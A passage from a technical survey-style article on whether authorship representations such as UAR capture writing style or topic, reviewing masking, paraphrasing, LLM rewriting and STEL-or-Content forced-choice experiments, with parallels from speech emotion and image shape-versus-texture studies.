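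Other researchers avoid the mismatch by not masking text for neural networks. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) applied POSNoise to every non-neural method but to none of the neural ones, because the neural methods start from vectors that encode word meanings, and masking would disrupt those vectors.

The results in Wang's survey broadly fit this worry. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) presents a verification method built on models of each author's grammar, and POSNoise improved its results on all twelve collections of text. In contrast, two masks lowered the recall of the contrastive networks in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025). Recall in the top eight search results fell from 22.60 out of 100 without masking to 19.14 with a mask based on parts of speech and 10.34 with a mask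 based on a list of very common words, although a mask designed as a training method did better than no masking. Wang does not attribute the difference to the type of model alone, because the studies with gains and the studies with losses also differ in what they masked and in the task.

### Topic that survives the mask

Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate style from content, so they expect that even their masked networks learned a little about topic.

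Halvani and Graner trained a simple classifier to sort texts by topic from function words alone. It was right 56% of the time on a news collection with four topics (guessing would give about 25%), 35% on Yahoo Answers questions with ten topics (about 10%), and 70% on BBC news with five (about 20%). Accuracy was similar on text masked with POSNoise and up to about 35 percentage points higher on full text. The mask therefore removes a great deal of topic information but leaves enough for a classifier to do far better than chance.

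Pronouns can reveal topic, since a question about a marriage will probably contain "he", "she" and "my" more often than a question about algebra. Careful feature selection can reduce the problem. In the Greek newspaper study by Mikros and Argiri, a topic classifier did no better than chance once the researchers had cut the features down to a chosen set of 22. Masking by part of speech involves no such selection, so a network trained on the masked text could still use pronouns and prepositions to match some authors by subject. A researcher could estimate this risk by training a topic classifier on the masked text and reporting its accuracy next to the authorship score.

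### Style that disappears with the words

Masking also removes style, because people differ in which content words they choose. One reviewer writes "kids" where another writes "children", and a habitual misspelling of "definitely" disappears when the adverb is masked. Wang and colleagues accept that Grande may hide some style, which could explain the small drop in its scores if the network relied mainly on style. In that case, the drop would support their conclusion rather than weaken it.

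Wang's survey describes experiments by Sundararajan and Woodard in which the effect of hiding words depended heavily on the words hidden and the texts used. Their model predicts each character from the ones before it. When they hid all common nouns in Guardian articles and tested across topics, accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.4% to 69.1%. Hiding only names raised it to 80.3%, and in tests across genres, from 69.8% to 82.6%. Together with the Xtra-Lite result on fan fiction, these results make names the safest words to hide, and Wang agrees.

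On IMDb film reviews, though, hiding the common nouns cut accuracy from 64.8% to 50.5%. Some of that drop may come from losing topic cues, since reviewers have favourite kinds of film, such as westerns, and some from losing stylistic habits, such as calling every film a "flick". The drop alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

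## What does rewriting a text while keeping its meaning show?

Paraphrasing does the reverse of masking, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the wording. If someone paraphrases the beekeeper's posts, a representation that matches authors by topic should still match the posts to the beekeeper, because they are still about bees, while one that relies on style should fail to. Paraphrasing needs no retraining, so unlike the masking experiment, it tests the network that learned from full text.

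Authorship researchers usually rewrite a text to change its whole style at once. Controlled rewriting can be narrower and change only one named confound, or only the wording of a benchmark prompt.

### Paraphrasing the queries

Wang and colleagues used STRAP, a paraphraser that Krishna and colleagues published in 2020. It is a version of the language model GPT-2, further trained on a large collection of English paraphrases. STRAP rewrites one sentence at a time, and early trials showed that it kept the meaning of some texts much better than others. Each query is an episode of 16 documents, and the researchers treated it as follows:

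- They paraphrased every sentence in all 16 documents.
- They compared each sentence with its paraphrase using BERTScore, which estimates similarity of meaning by matching up the words of two sentences through a language model's vectors. They then averaged the scores within each document.
- They dropped the eight documents with the lowest averages, from both the paraphrased query and the original one.
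- They ran the search once with the eight remaining originals and once with their paraphrases.

The targets stayed in their authors' own words. The table gives the MRR for UAR and SBERT, the model of meaning that UAR's training starts from.

| Source | Model | Original queries | Paraphrased queries | Fall | Fall as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | UAR | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.237 | 90% |
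| Reddit | SBERT | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 40% |
| Amazon | UAR | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.241 | 91% |
| Amazon | SBERT | 0.165 | 0.069 | 0.096 | 58% |
| Fan fiction | UAR | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.186 | 57% |
| Fan fiction | SBERT | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.036 | 18% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that both models use style to some extent, and that UAR captures it much more than SBERT does. They base the comparison on the absolute falls, which differ significantly between the two models in all three sources.

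The starting scores partly skew that comparison. SBERT starts at 0.043 on Reddit, so its score could not have fallen by more than that, however much it depended on style. On Amazon it could not have fallen by more than 0.165, which is still less than UAR lost. Fan fiction is the only dataset where SBERT started high enough to fall as far as UAR did.

Relative falls give a fairer comparison, because a target pushed ten times further down the list loses 90% of its reciprocal rank wherever it started. In relative terms, UAR still loses more than SBERT everywhere, but on Reddit it loses a little over twice as much, compared with fourteen times as much in absolute terms.

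On Amazon and fan fiction, UAR scores well above SBERT before paraphrasing but below it afterwards. Authorship training seems to have made the network worse at finding an author from whatever the paraphrases preserve, as one would expect if the training moved it away from content and towards style.

UAR still scores well above chance on the paraphrases. A random ranking of the 121,000 Reddit test authors would score about 0.0001, and UAR scores 0.026, some 250 times higher. It must be using either the content of the paraphrases or traces of style that STRAP left in them. UAR keeps the most of its score on fan fiction, where the masking experiments suggested that it had learned to match authors by the names of their characters.

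Wang and colleagues repeated the Reddit test with UAR networks trained on different numbers of authors. Paraphrasing the queries cut the MRR from 0.188 to 0.019 for the network trained on about 100,000 authors, from 0.263 to 0.026 for the one trained on a million, and from 0.293 to 0.032 for the one trained on five million. The absolute fall grows with the number of authors, and the researchers suggest that better attribution may come at least partly from greater sensitivity to style. But the relative fall is about 90% for all three networks. Between the network trained on the fewest authors and the one trained on the most, the MRR rises by 68% on paraphrased queries, slightly more than the 56% rise on original queries. These figures are therefore no evidence that style accounts for a larger share of the success of networks trained on more authors, although those networks do better overall.

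### Whether the meaning survived

The argument depends on the paraphrases keeping the content of the original queries. To check this, Wang and colleagues compared the queries and their paraphrases with sentence pairs from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus that human annotators had judged to be paraphrases. They measured similarity in meaning with BERTScore and the amount of rewording with normalised edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other and adjusts for length. On both measures, the distributions overlapped substantially with those of the human-approved pairs. The researchers conclude that poor paraphrasing did not cause the fall.

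They also checked whether queries fell further down the ranking when their paraphrases lost more meaning, as measured by BERTScore. If UAR relied heavily on content, BERTScore and the change in rank should have a strong negative correlation. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.015 on Amazon, −0.019 on Reddit and −0.092 on fan fiction.

These near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A low BERTScore probably also goes with heavier rewording, so even a network that relied entirely on style should have produced a negative correlation. The lack of one suggests that BERTScore varied too little among these queries, or was too noisy, to predict anything. The researchers had already narrowed its range by removing the lowest-scoring half of each query. That filter probably also kept the documents that STRAP had changed least, in which case a more thorough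 paraphrase would have hurt UAR even more.

An average score can also hide the loss of a single identifying detail. If a paraphraser turns "my Langstroth hive" into "my hive", the sentence means nearly the same, but "Langstroth" may have been the best clue to the author. SBERT's score fell 58% on Amazon reviews, where product names are common. Wang and colleagues interpret SBERT's lower scores as a sign that its vectors hold some style, but the paraphraser may equally have removed or garbled product names that SBERT was using.

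Human judges also have trouble telling whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators judged 81.8% of a language model's rewrites consistent with the original claims, but they often disagreed about which ones had changed, with a kappa of 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Stronger rewriters and a case where topic is enough

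Models newer than GPT-2 can rewrite a whole message at once. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested how well two methods could identify who wrote a message before and after an AI writing assistant revised it. One method was UAR, and the other was a conventional classifier that counts words and short sequences of characters. They gave both methods examples of each author's original writing.

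Their main rewriter was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. Under the "heavy" prompt, it rewrote each message for clarity and professionalism. The percentages below are the share of messages that each method attributed to the right author.

| Texts | Candidate authors | Method | Original | Heavily rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | UAR | 81.5% | 15.0% |
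| Personal blogs | 50 | Word and character counts | 81.0% | 42.5% |
| Enron emails | 20 | UAR | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| Enron emails | 20 | Word and character counts | 93.8% | 65.1% |
| Reuters news | 25 | UAR | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Reuters news | 25 | Word and character counts | 91.0% | 81.0% |

The two methods are almost equally accurate on the original blogs, but after rewriting, UAR's accuracy falls by 66.5 percentage points and the counting method's by 38.5. The methods therefore differ greatly in what they rely on, which could not be seen from their accuracy on the original texts. The counting method can still use any topical words that the assistant leaves in place.

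On the news articles, UAR loses just one point, which is not statistically significant. Each Reuters journalist in this collection covers a fixed beat, so the topic of an article says a lot about who wrote it. Malik and Awan also tried a method that uses only function words, and its accuracy on the news did drop substantially. The assistant had changed the style of the articles, then, and UAR could apparently still recognise the journalists by their subjects. (News prose may also be closer to the assistant's own polished style than a blog is, which would leave less to change.)

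How much UAR relies on topic and on style depends on the texts and on the other candidates. Someone who tested it only on blogs might conclude that it ignores topic, while a test only on news might lead them to conclude that it ignores style.

Heavier rewriting lowered scores more. On the blogs, the counting method's score fell by 5.0 points when the assistant was instructed only to correct grammar and spelling (the light prompt), compared with 38.5 points under the heavy prompt. Under a third prompt, the assistant was instructed to improve the text while preserving the author's voice, but its rewriting still removed most of what UAR could use. The heavy prompt had similar effects with the commercial models GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, whose rewrites lowered UAR's score by between 52.5 and 60.5 points on the blogs and emails.

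As a control, Malik and Awan ran the messages through a grammar corrector that isn't a generative model, and UAR lost 15 points instead of 66.5. This shows that not every edit makes UAR collapse. But a grammar corrector presumably changes far fewer words than a full rewrite, so the control doesn't show how UAR would respond to an equally large edit that preserved style. Grammar correction also changes style, because habitual mistakes are part of how a person writes. Malik and Awan list human edits of matching size as future work.

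Many of the Enron emails also contained sign-off names and quoted text, which the assistant could remove along with the style. When the researchers stripped these out beforehand, UAR's accuracy on the emails before rewriting fell from 71% to 58%, and the loss from rewriting shrank from 52.5 points to 39. Some of the original loss probably came from the assistant dropping or altering names rather than changing the style.

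They also shuffled the words of each text at random. UAR's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 20.5%, while the accuracy of MiniLM, a small model of meaning, fell only from 38.5% to 36.0%. They take this as evidence that UAR is sensitive to style. This check is harder to interpret, because shuffling keeps all the topic words but also produces text unlike anything in UAR's training, and that alone could explain the fall.

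*ECHO* (2026) gives more direct evidence that rewriting affects style more than content, because it measures the two separately. The study tries to link anonymous peer reviews to submissions, and measures how much each kind of clue helps in bits, where one bit is worth about as much as halving the number of candidates. When a language model paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English, the value of stylistic clues fell from 0.43 bits to 0.17, while that of content clues fell only from 1.12 to 1.09. The correct candidate still appeared in the top ten 49.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% without rewriting and 5.3% by chance.

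### The rewriter's own style

A paraphrase always has a style of its own. In the earlier example, Ann always writes "whilst" and posts about bees, and Ben always writes "while" and posts about trains. If a paraphraser always writes "while", Ann's rewritten post is still about bees but now uses Ben's wording. A network that compares both topic and wording will pick Ben if it gives more weight to wording, even though topic alone would have been enough to identify Ann. It can still identify Ben from his rewritten posts, because he already writes like the paraphraser.

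Wang and colleagues' result could partly reflect this. UAR may have ranked the paraphrased queries near authors who write like STRAP, rather than only failing to find the right authors. This would still show that UAR responds strongly to style. But UAR's reduced performance would then be a poor estimate of how well it could do without any stylistic information. It could also explain why UAR ended up behind SBERT.

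Current language models share a strong style of this kind. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. All three models shifted each feature in the same direction. For instance, they used fewer function words, contractions and first-person pronouns, and they chose longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Asking them to "rewrite" a story had the same effect as asking them to "improve" it. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but did not reverse them. Switching from one of these models to another would therefore not remove the problem.

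There is also no obvious neutral style to aim for. In *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) use "neutral" paraphrases as a common starting point for comparing authors, but concede that it is debatable whether such a style exists. In their tests, asking for a neutral style worked about as well as asking for a plain paraphrase, and both worked better than asking for a Shakespearean one.

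There is some evidence that paraphrasing does more than add one rewriter's habits. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) trained a network to help recover original texts from their paraphrases, without author labels. When the researchers used it to judge whether two texts had the same author, it reached an AUROC of 0.74, second only to UAR among the representations they compared. A network that had learned only one paraphraser's quirks would have been little use for this, so the difference between a text and its paraphrase must contain something that identifies authors. That could include details the paraphrase dropped as well as style.

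A simple control for an authorship search would be to paraphrase the targets as well as the queries. All the texts would then carry the paraphraser's style, so that style would no longer favour the wrong authors. If UAR's MRR on Reddit recovered from 0.026 to, say, 0.15, much of the original fall would have come from the mismatch between STRAP's style in the queries and the authors' own style in the targets. If it stayed near 0.03, UAR must rely on something that the paraphrases had removed. The control couldn't show whether that was style or a detail such as a brand name, because a detail missing from both texts can't help to match them.

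### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed the same idea into a general correction. They study reward models, which score a language model's responses and help to train it. To find out whether some attribute, such as a positive tone, raises the score, they want to change that attribute in a response and measure how the score changes. But a language model asked to change the tone will often fix typos or tidy the formatting too, which may itself affect the score.

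Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original attribute, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Let $R$ be the reward, $y$ a response that has the attribute, and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ and $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ rewrites of it without and with the attribute. The single-rewrite estimate is

$$R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0))$$

and the double-rewrite estimate is

$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0))$$

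In the second formula, both texts have been through the rewriter, so both have had their typos fixed.

Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that should have no effect on the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One typo-filled review began with "It" and had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also corrected the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with "It" again, the reward stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that an opening vowel lowers the reward. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, the correct value.

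As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of reviews with and without an opening vowel both moved further below zero across the whole dataset. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The researchers prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the reward whether or not the attribute is present. If the rewriter's side effects are worth $e$ on average in both directions, the estimate is then

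$$(R_1 + e) - (R_0 + e) = R_1 - R_0$$

where $R_1$ and $R_0$ are the rewards with and without the attribute, apart from those side effects. The first assumption fails if, for instance, a rewriter adds detail when it makes a text formal and cuts detail when it makes it casual. The method also can't check whether the rewriter changed the intended attribute properly, and Reber and colleagues accept that this remains a matter of judgement.

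A researcher could apply this directly to a style representation for a single attribute such as formality, by making a formal text casual and then formal again. A detail lost in the first rewrite would usually be missing from the second too, so it would affect both rewrites alike. This is much harder with a person's whole style, because the second rewrite would have to imitate the author, and a poor imitation could produce the same result as a representation that ignores style. Rankings also don't add up in the way the second assumption requires, so it would be safer to apply the correction to the similarity between two vectors than to the MRR, though similarity may not be additive either.

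### Rewriting into a chosen author's style

*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) reports a test of how well language models imitate authors. The researchers had GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 96 short texts by Stéphane Tufféry in the styles of Marcel Proust, Louis-Ferdinand Céline and Marguerite Yourcenar. The original texts all tell the same story of a Paris bus journey in different styles. A classifier trained on short sequences of characters correctly attributed 96.6% of genuine passages by the three novelists. It attributed 66.4% of the imitations to the intended author, compared with 33% expected from guessing. It attributed 84% of Mistral's Proust imitations to Proust, but only 49% of GPT-4o's.

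The study then tests whether 13 general-purpose text representations respond to these styles. It measures how widely the vectors of each group of texts spread out, and correlates differences in spread with differences in features such as sentence length, letter frequencies and the density of names. The highest correlation reported for any author was 0.212 for the genuine passages and 0.175 for the imitations, which all tell the same story. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, but even a correlation of 0.212 accounts for less than 5% of the variation.

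The researchers conclude that the representations are weakly to moderately sensitive to an author's style, and that some of this sensitivity remains when language models imitate the style. Keeping the story fixed is an advantage, because the novelists' own passages also differ in subject. But the strongest correlations are mostly with the density of names of people, places and organisations, which is at least as much a matter of content as of style. The patterns also differed between the three language models, so the imitations contained traces of the model as well as of the novelist. The study compares whole groups of texts rather than each text with its own rewrite, so it can't show how far a given change of style moves a vector.

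### The same test on speech

Speech allows a cleaner version of this test, because a computer can read a transcript aloud in a neutral voice, which keeps the words but removes the speaker's tone. In *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2022) used this test on models that estimate emotion from recordings. Their best model's agreement with human ratings of valence (how positive the speaker feels) fell only from 0.635 to 0.426, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The model had therefore learned to use what people said as well as how they sounded. A follow-up, *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022), used different synthesis software. Agreement fell from 0.634 to 0.386 for valence and from 0.745 to 0.041 for arousal (how excited the speaker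 is). The near-total loss for arousal suggests that the synthetic voice had removed the emotional tone, so the model was probably getting valence from the words.

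## Which wins when style and content point to different answers?

In a forced-choice test, style and content point to different answers, so the choice shows which one has more influence on the representation. With masking and rewriting, researchers remove something from a text and then have to interpret the drop in a score. The usual forced-choice test for writing is STEL-or-Content, which developed out of an earlier test called STEL.

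### The STEL test

Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, wanted to know whether a model registers style when content can't help it. Each item has two pairs of sentences. The sentences in a pair are paraphrases of each other, and both pairs differ in the same respect, such as formality. In this item from the test, the first pair serves as the anchors:

| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
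| Anchors | r u a fan of them or something? | Are you one of their fans? |
| Sentences to order | Oh yea and that young dr got a bad haircut. | Oh, and also, that young physician got an unflattering haircut. |

The model has to put the two haircut sentences in the same stylistic order as the anchors. With anchors $A_1$ and $A_2$ and sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, it keeps the order $S_1, S_2$ if

$$(1-\text{sim}(A_1,S_1))^2 + (1-\text{sim}(A_2,S_2))^2 < (1-\text{sim}(A_1,S_2))^2 + (1-\text{sim}(A_2,S_1))^2$$

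and otherwise reverses it. Similarity is at most 1, so each squared term grows as two sentences become less alike, and the rule picks the pairing with the smaller total mismatch. Both pairings compare haircuts with fans, so content gives no reason to favour either. A model with no sense of style would be right half the time.

The test has 1,830 items: 815 on formality, 815 on simple versus complex wording, 100 on contractions and 100 on number substitution, such as "4ever" for "forever". For formality and complexity, Wegmann and Nguyen kept only items on which at least three of five annotators chose the intended order. That left 822 of 918 formality candidates (they later dropped seven at random) but only 815 of 1,195 complexity candidates, so people often can't tell which of two sentences is simpler.

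A good STEL score shows that differences in style affect the distances between vectors, but not whether they would outweigh a difference in content. Wegmann and Nguyen suggested a further test for that.

### Three sentences and a forced choice

Wegmann and colleagues built it a year later by rearranging the STEL items. In the example above, the query is "r u a fan of them or something?" and the two candidates are:

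- "Oh yea and that young dr got a bad haircut", which has the same style and different content;
- "Are you one of their fans?", which has the same content and a different style.

The model is right if its vector for the query is closer to the haircut sentence. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, scores 0.80 on STEL without authorship training, but only 0.05 on STEL-or-Content.

RoBERTa scores far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing because it favors the paraphrase. The paraphrase usually shares many words with the query and the other sentence shares hardly any, so a model that compares meanings will choose the paraphrase nearly every time and score close to 0.

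A simplified model of distance makes this clearer. Suppose the distance between two texts is their difference in style times a weight $w_s$, plus their difference in content times a weight $w_c$. The paraphrase differs from the query only in style, by an amount $d_s$, and the other candidate differs only in content, by $d_c$. The model is then right when

$$w_s d_s > w_c d_c$$

Multiplying both weights by ten doesn't change the score, which depends only on the weight of style relative to content. On STEL, the content differences are the same for both pairings, so even a small $w_s$ is enough to pick the correct one. RoBERTa's two scores are therefore compatible, because its vectors vary with style but vary much more with content.

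The result also depends on $d_s$ and $d_c$, which are properties of the sentences, not the model. Suppose a formal rewrite changes style by 8 units, expanding "it's" to "it is" changes style by 1, and switching to an unrelated sentence changes content by 5. A model that weights style and content equally will pass the formality item and fail the contraction item. To pass both, it would have to weight style more than five times as heavily as content.

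For some items, the answer marked correct may be wrong. STEL guarantees only that one sentence in each pair is more formal than the other. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (very casual) to 10 (very formal), the query is at 4, its formal paraphrase is at 5 and the sentence meant to match its style is at 1. The paraphrase is closer in formality, so a perfect measure of formality would choose it and be marked wrong. Wegmann and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon. But Wegmann and Nguyen had tried a version of STEL with only one anchor, which has the same flaw. With one anchor, the majority of annotators chose the intended answer for 78% of the formality items and only 54% of the complexity items that annotators had ordered correctly with both anchors. Even a perfect model of style may therefore score well below 1 on STEL-or-Content.

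### Authors from the same conversation

Wegmann and colleagues used the new test to compare ways of training an authorship representation. They took posts from 100 subreddits (Reddit's forums) and made 210,000 training examples, each with two posts by one author and one post by somebody else. They made three versions of these examples, keeping the two same-author posts fixed and drawing the other author's post from the same conversation as the first post, from the same subreddit, or at random. They then trained RoBERTa on each version with three random seeds and measured how well it told same-author pairs from different-author pairs. The table gives the average AUROC.

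| Source of the other author's post in training | Test: same conversation | Test: same subreddit | Test: random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorship training | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Same subreddit | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Same conversation | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The network trained on random pairs gets the best score in the table, 0.79. But on posts from the same conversation it falls to 0.58, not far above RoBERTa with no authorship training. In about 56% of the same-author pairs, both posts came from the same subreddit, compared with only 1% or 2% of the random different-author pairs, so the network could do well by detecting whether two posts were on the same subject. The network trained on same-conversation pairs scores about 0.70 on all three tests.

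Researchers who tested only on random pairs would therefore choose the network that had learned the least style. STEL-or-Content ranks the networks the other way round. These are the scores for a variant of the training that compares all three posts at once, which did better on this test than training on pairs:

| Source of the other author's post in training | STEL | STEL-or-Content |
|---|---|---|
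| No authorship training | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Same subreddit | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Authorship training raises the score from 0.05 to 0.24 even without control for content, and drawing both authors from one conversation raises it to 0.42. This suggests that training on authors shifts the balance towards style, and more so when topic is less useful.

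The average of 0.42 combines very different scores. The network scores 0.69 on formality, 0.24 on complexity, 0.04 on contractions and 0.03 on number substitution. Formality and complexity affect the average most because each has eight times as many items as either of the other two. In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested Wegmann and colleagues' network on the same four kinds of item plus emoji use, weighted all five equally, and got an average of 0.22.

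Drawing posts from the same conversation also controls for content only roughly. In a training example shown by Patel and colleagues, both posts by the same author praise a Spider-Man game, while the other author's post complains that there is no Android version, so content still gives the right answer. Wegmann and colleagues note that if one post mentions "my husband" and another in the same conversation mentions "my wife", the posts probably have different authors, even if their styles are similar.

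When 14,756 posts were sorted into seven clusters by the network's vectors, two posts by the same author landed in the same cluster 46.2% of the time, compared with 20.1% for random assignment. The clearest patterns were typing habits, such as leaving out the final full stop, writing "i" for "I" and using line breaks. One cluster consisted mostly of posts with curved apostrophes instead of straight ones. None of these patterns is topic, but the shape of an apostrophe probably depends on the writer's phone or keyboard, so some of what remains after controlling for content may not be style either.

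### Why the STEL scores fell

All three training methods lowered the STEL score from 0.80 to 0.71, so the networks seem to have lost some information about style. For the same-conversation network, the scores for formality and contractions hardly changed, but the score for complexity fell from 0.73 to 0.59 and the score for number substitution fell from 0.94 to 0.65.

Wegmann and colleagues noticed that number substitution tends to appear in particular conversations and on particular topics. It may therefore vary a lot within one person's posts, which would make it a poor clue to authorship, so training wouldn't reward the network for keeping it. For complexity, they read the items that RoBERTa consistently got right before training and wrong afterwards. They judged 50 of those 55 items ambiguous or otherwise faulty, compared with 29 of the 41 items that went from wrong to right. Some of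 the fall in accuracy may therefore come from faulty items.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. Wegmann and Nguyen had reported a score of only 0.61 for RoBERTa on STEL the year before, and compared with that figure, the training would have raised the score.

### Whether the network just avoids shared content

A model could do well on STEL-or-Content without representing style if it placed texts with the same content far apart. Wegmann and colleagues raise this possibility, and their training data give some reason for concern. When they controlled for conversation, the two posts in every different-author pair came from the same conversation, but this was true of only 27% of same-author pairs, so a shared subject became a sign that two posts had different authors.

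They give two reasons for thinking that the network didn't simply learn to penalise shared content. First, it scores about the same on all three authorship tests, whereas a network that penalised shared subjects should do worse on random pairs, where mainly the same-author posts share a subject. Second, it does as well as the other trained networks on STEL, where avoiding shared content doesn't help. The STEL result shows that the network registers style, but it could do that and still penalise shared content, so the authorship scores are the better evidence.

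The contraction items also suggest that the network does not push shared content away. In these items the paraphrase is almost a copy of the query, so a network that did this should choose the unrelated sentence and be right nearly every time. The network was right 4% of the time. A representation also has limited ability to push shared content away because it encodes each text separately, so identical texts always get the same vector and are as close as possible. A model that reads both texts together does not have this limit.

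### Current scores

*mStyleDistance* (2025) extended STEL-or-Content to other languages, and STEB, a 2026 benchmark, includes a related test over 11 English datasets. Rivera Soto and colleagues add a distractor, a text with the same content as the reference texts but a different style, and measure how often a model still matches the styles correctly. They report the results as a content independence score.

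| Representation | Content independence (%) |
|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 44.2 |
| CISR (Wegmann and colleagues' network) | 32.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 29.1 |
| UAR (two versions) | 11.3 and 10.6 |
| RoBERTa base, no further training | 10.3 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, a model of meaning | 5.1 |

STEB doesn't state the score expected from guessing, which depends on the format. With one reference text and two candidates, as in STEL-or-Content, guessing would score 50%. With two reference texts and three candidates, there are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to match them, so guessing would score about 17%, and longer sets would lower this further. StyleDistance's 44% would be slightly worse than chance in the first format and much better in the second, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether style outweighs content in any one model.

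Patel and colleagues trained StyleDistance on artificial paraphrases that differ in style, and two of the 11 datasets in the comparison were part of its training data. Rivera Soto and colleagues report that StyleDistance's lead over CISR shrinks from 12 points to about 2 without the overlapping datasets.

GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model not trained on style or authorship, scores far above UAR here, though it's much worse at finding texts by the same author. This may be because its vectors also capture content poorly. A representation can score higher by capturing content less well, without capturing style any better. For example, one that captured neither would score at chance, while one that captured style fairly well and content very well could score below chance.

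UAR scored low on the forced choice, where style has to outweigh a sentence that means the same thing as the query. This can be compatible with the paraphrasing experiments, in which UAR lost about 90% of its MRR on Reddit when given rewritten queries. In an authorship search, none of the other authors' texts is a paraphrase of the query, so style only has to outweigh a looser similarity, such as that between two people's posts about bees.

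Text length also matters, because UAR normally combines up to 16 documents by one author but here gets a single sentence. Wegmann and Nguyen suggest adding longer texts and pairs of texts that say the same thing in different people's styles, which would bring the test closer to what an authorship representation is supposed to capture.

### Shape against texture in images

Computer vision researchers have used the same kind of forced choice, and their disagreement over it helps explain what it measures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) investigated whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. They first removed texture by turning photographs into silhouettes and line drawings, which the networks recognised much less well than people did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they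 might have failed because the pictures looked unfamiliar.

The researchers made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, went back to removing one cue at a time. They blurred fine detail to weaken texture. To break up shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3 × 3 grid mainly destroys the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. The table shows what share of their original accuracy ResNet-50 and people kept.

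| What the researchers weakened | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 80% | 98% |
| Overall shape | 83% | 97% |
| Local shape | 28% | 76% |

They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape and has no inherent bias towards texture. They also criticise the conflict images, because the added texture covers the background as well as the object and often includes pieces of outline and colour. People may have favoured shape partly because they answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes.

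The removal experiment also weakens the two cues unequally. Burgert and colleagues found that blurring leaves about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape. The network might have lost much more accuracy if they had weakened texture as thoroughly. Shuffling creates artificial edges between the squares, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar images. The researchers acknowledge that they reduce each cue rather than remove it, and that these side effects could influence the results.

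### Preferring a cue and needing it

Even with perfect images, the two experiments could give different answers about the same network, because a network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still classify correctly without it. Suppose a network gives each category three points for matching texture and two for matching local shape, then picks the category with the most points. It would label a cat with elephant skin "elephant", by three points to two. If the texture were removed from an ordinary cat, "cat" would still have two points from local shape, and the network would classify it correctly.

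An authorship model that adds up matches in topic and style, like one in the Ann and Ben example, could likewise follow topic when the two conflict but still match texts by style when topic is masked. Success on masked text therefore doesn't show that a model would follow style in a conflict, nor does a poor score on STEL-or-Content show that it would fail without content.

A forced choice also hides how strongly a model responds to either cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network that recognises the shape in 8% of the conflict images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape score as one that recognises the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from every category they had learned, they named the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. Most of their answers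 matched neither cue, and the usual score leaves those out.

Kim and colleagues solve this by showing shape and texture in separate images and scoring each one separately. A researcher could do something similar for text by measuring how far a sentence's vector moves when only the style changes and when only the content changes. STEL-or-Content records only which distance is larger, but the distances themselves would show whether a model's score improved because the model became more sensitive to style or less sensitive to content.

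## Does the representation carry over to new tasks and new topics?

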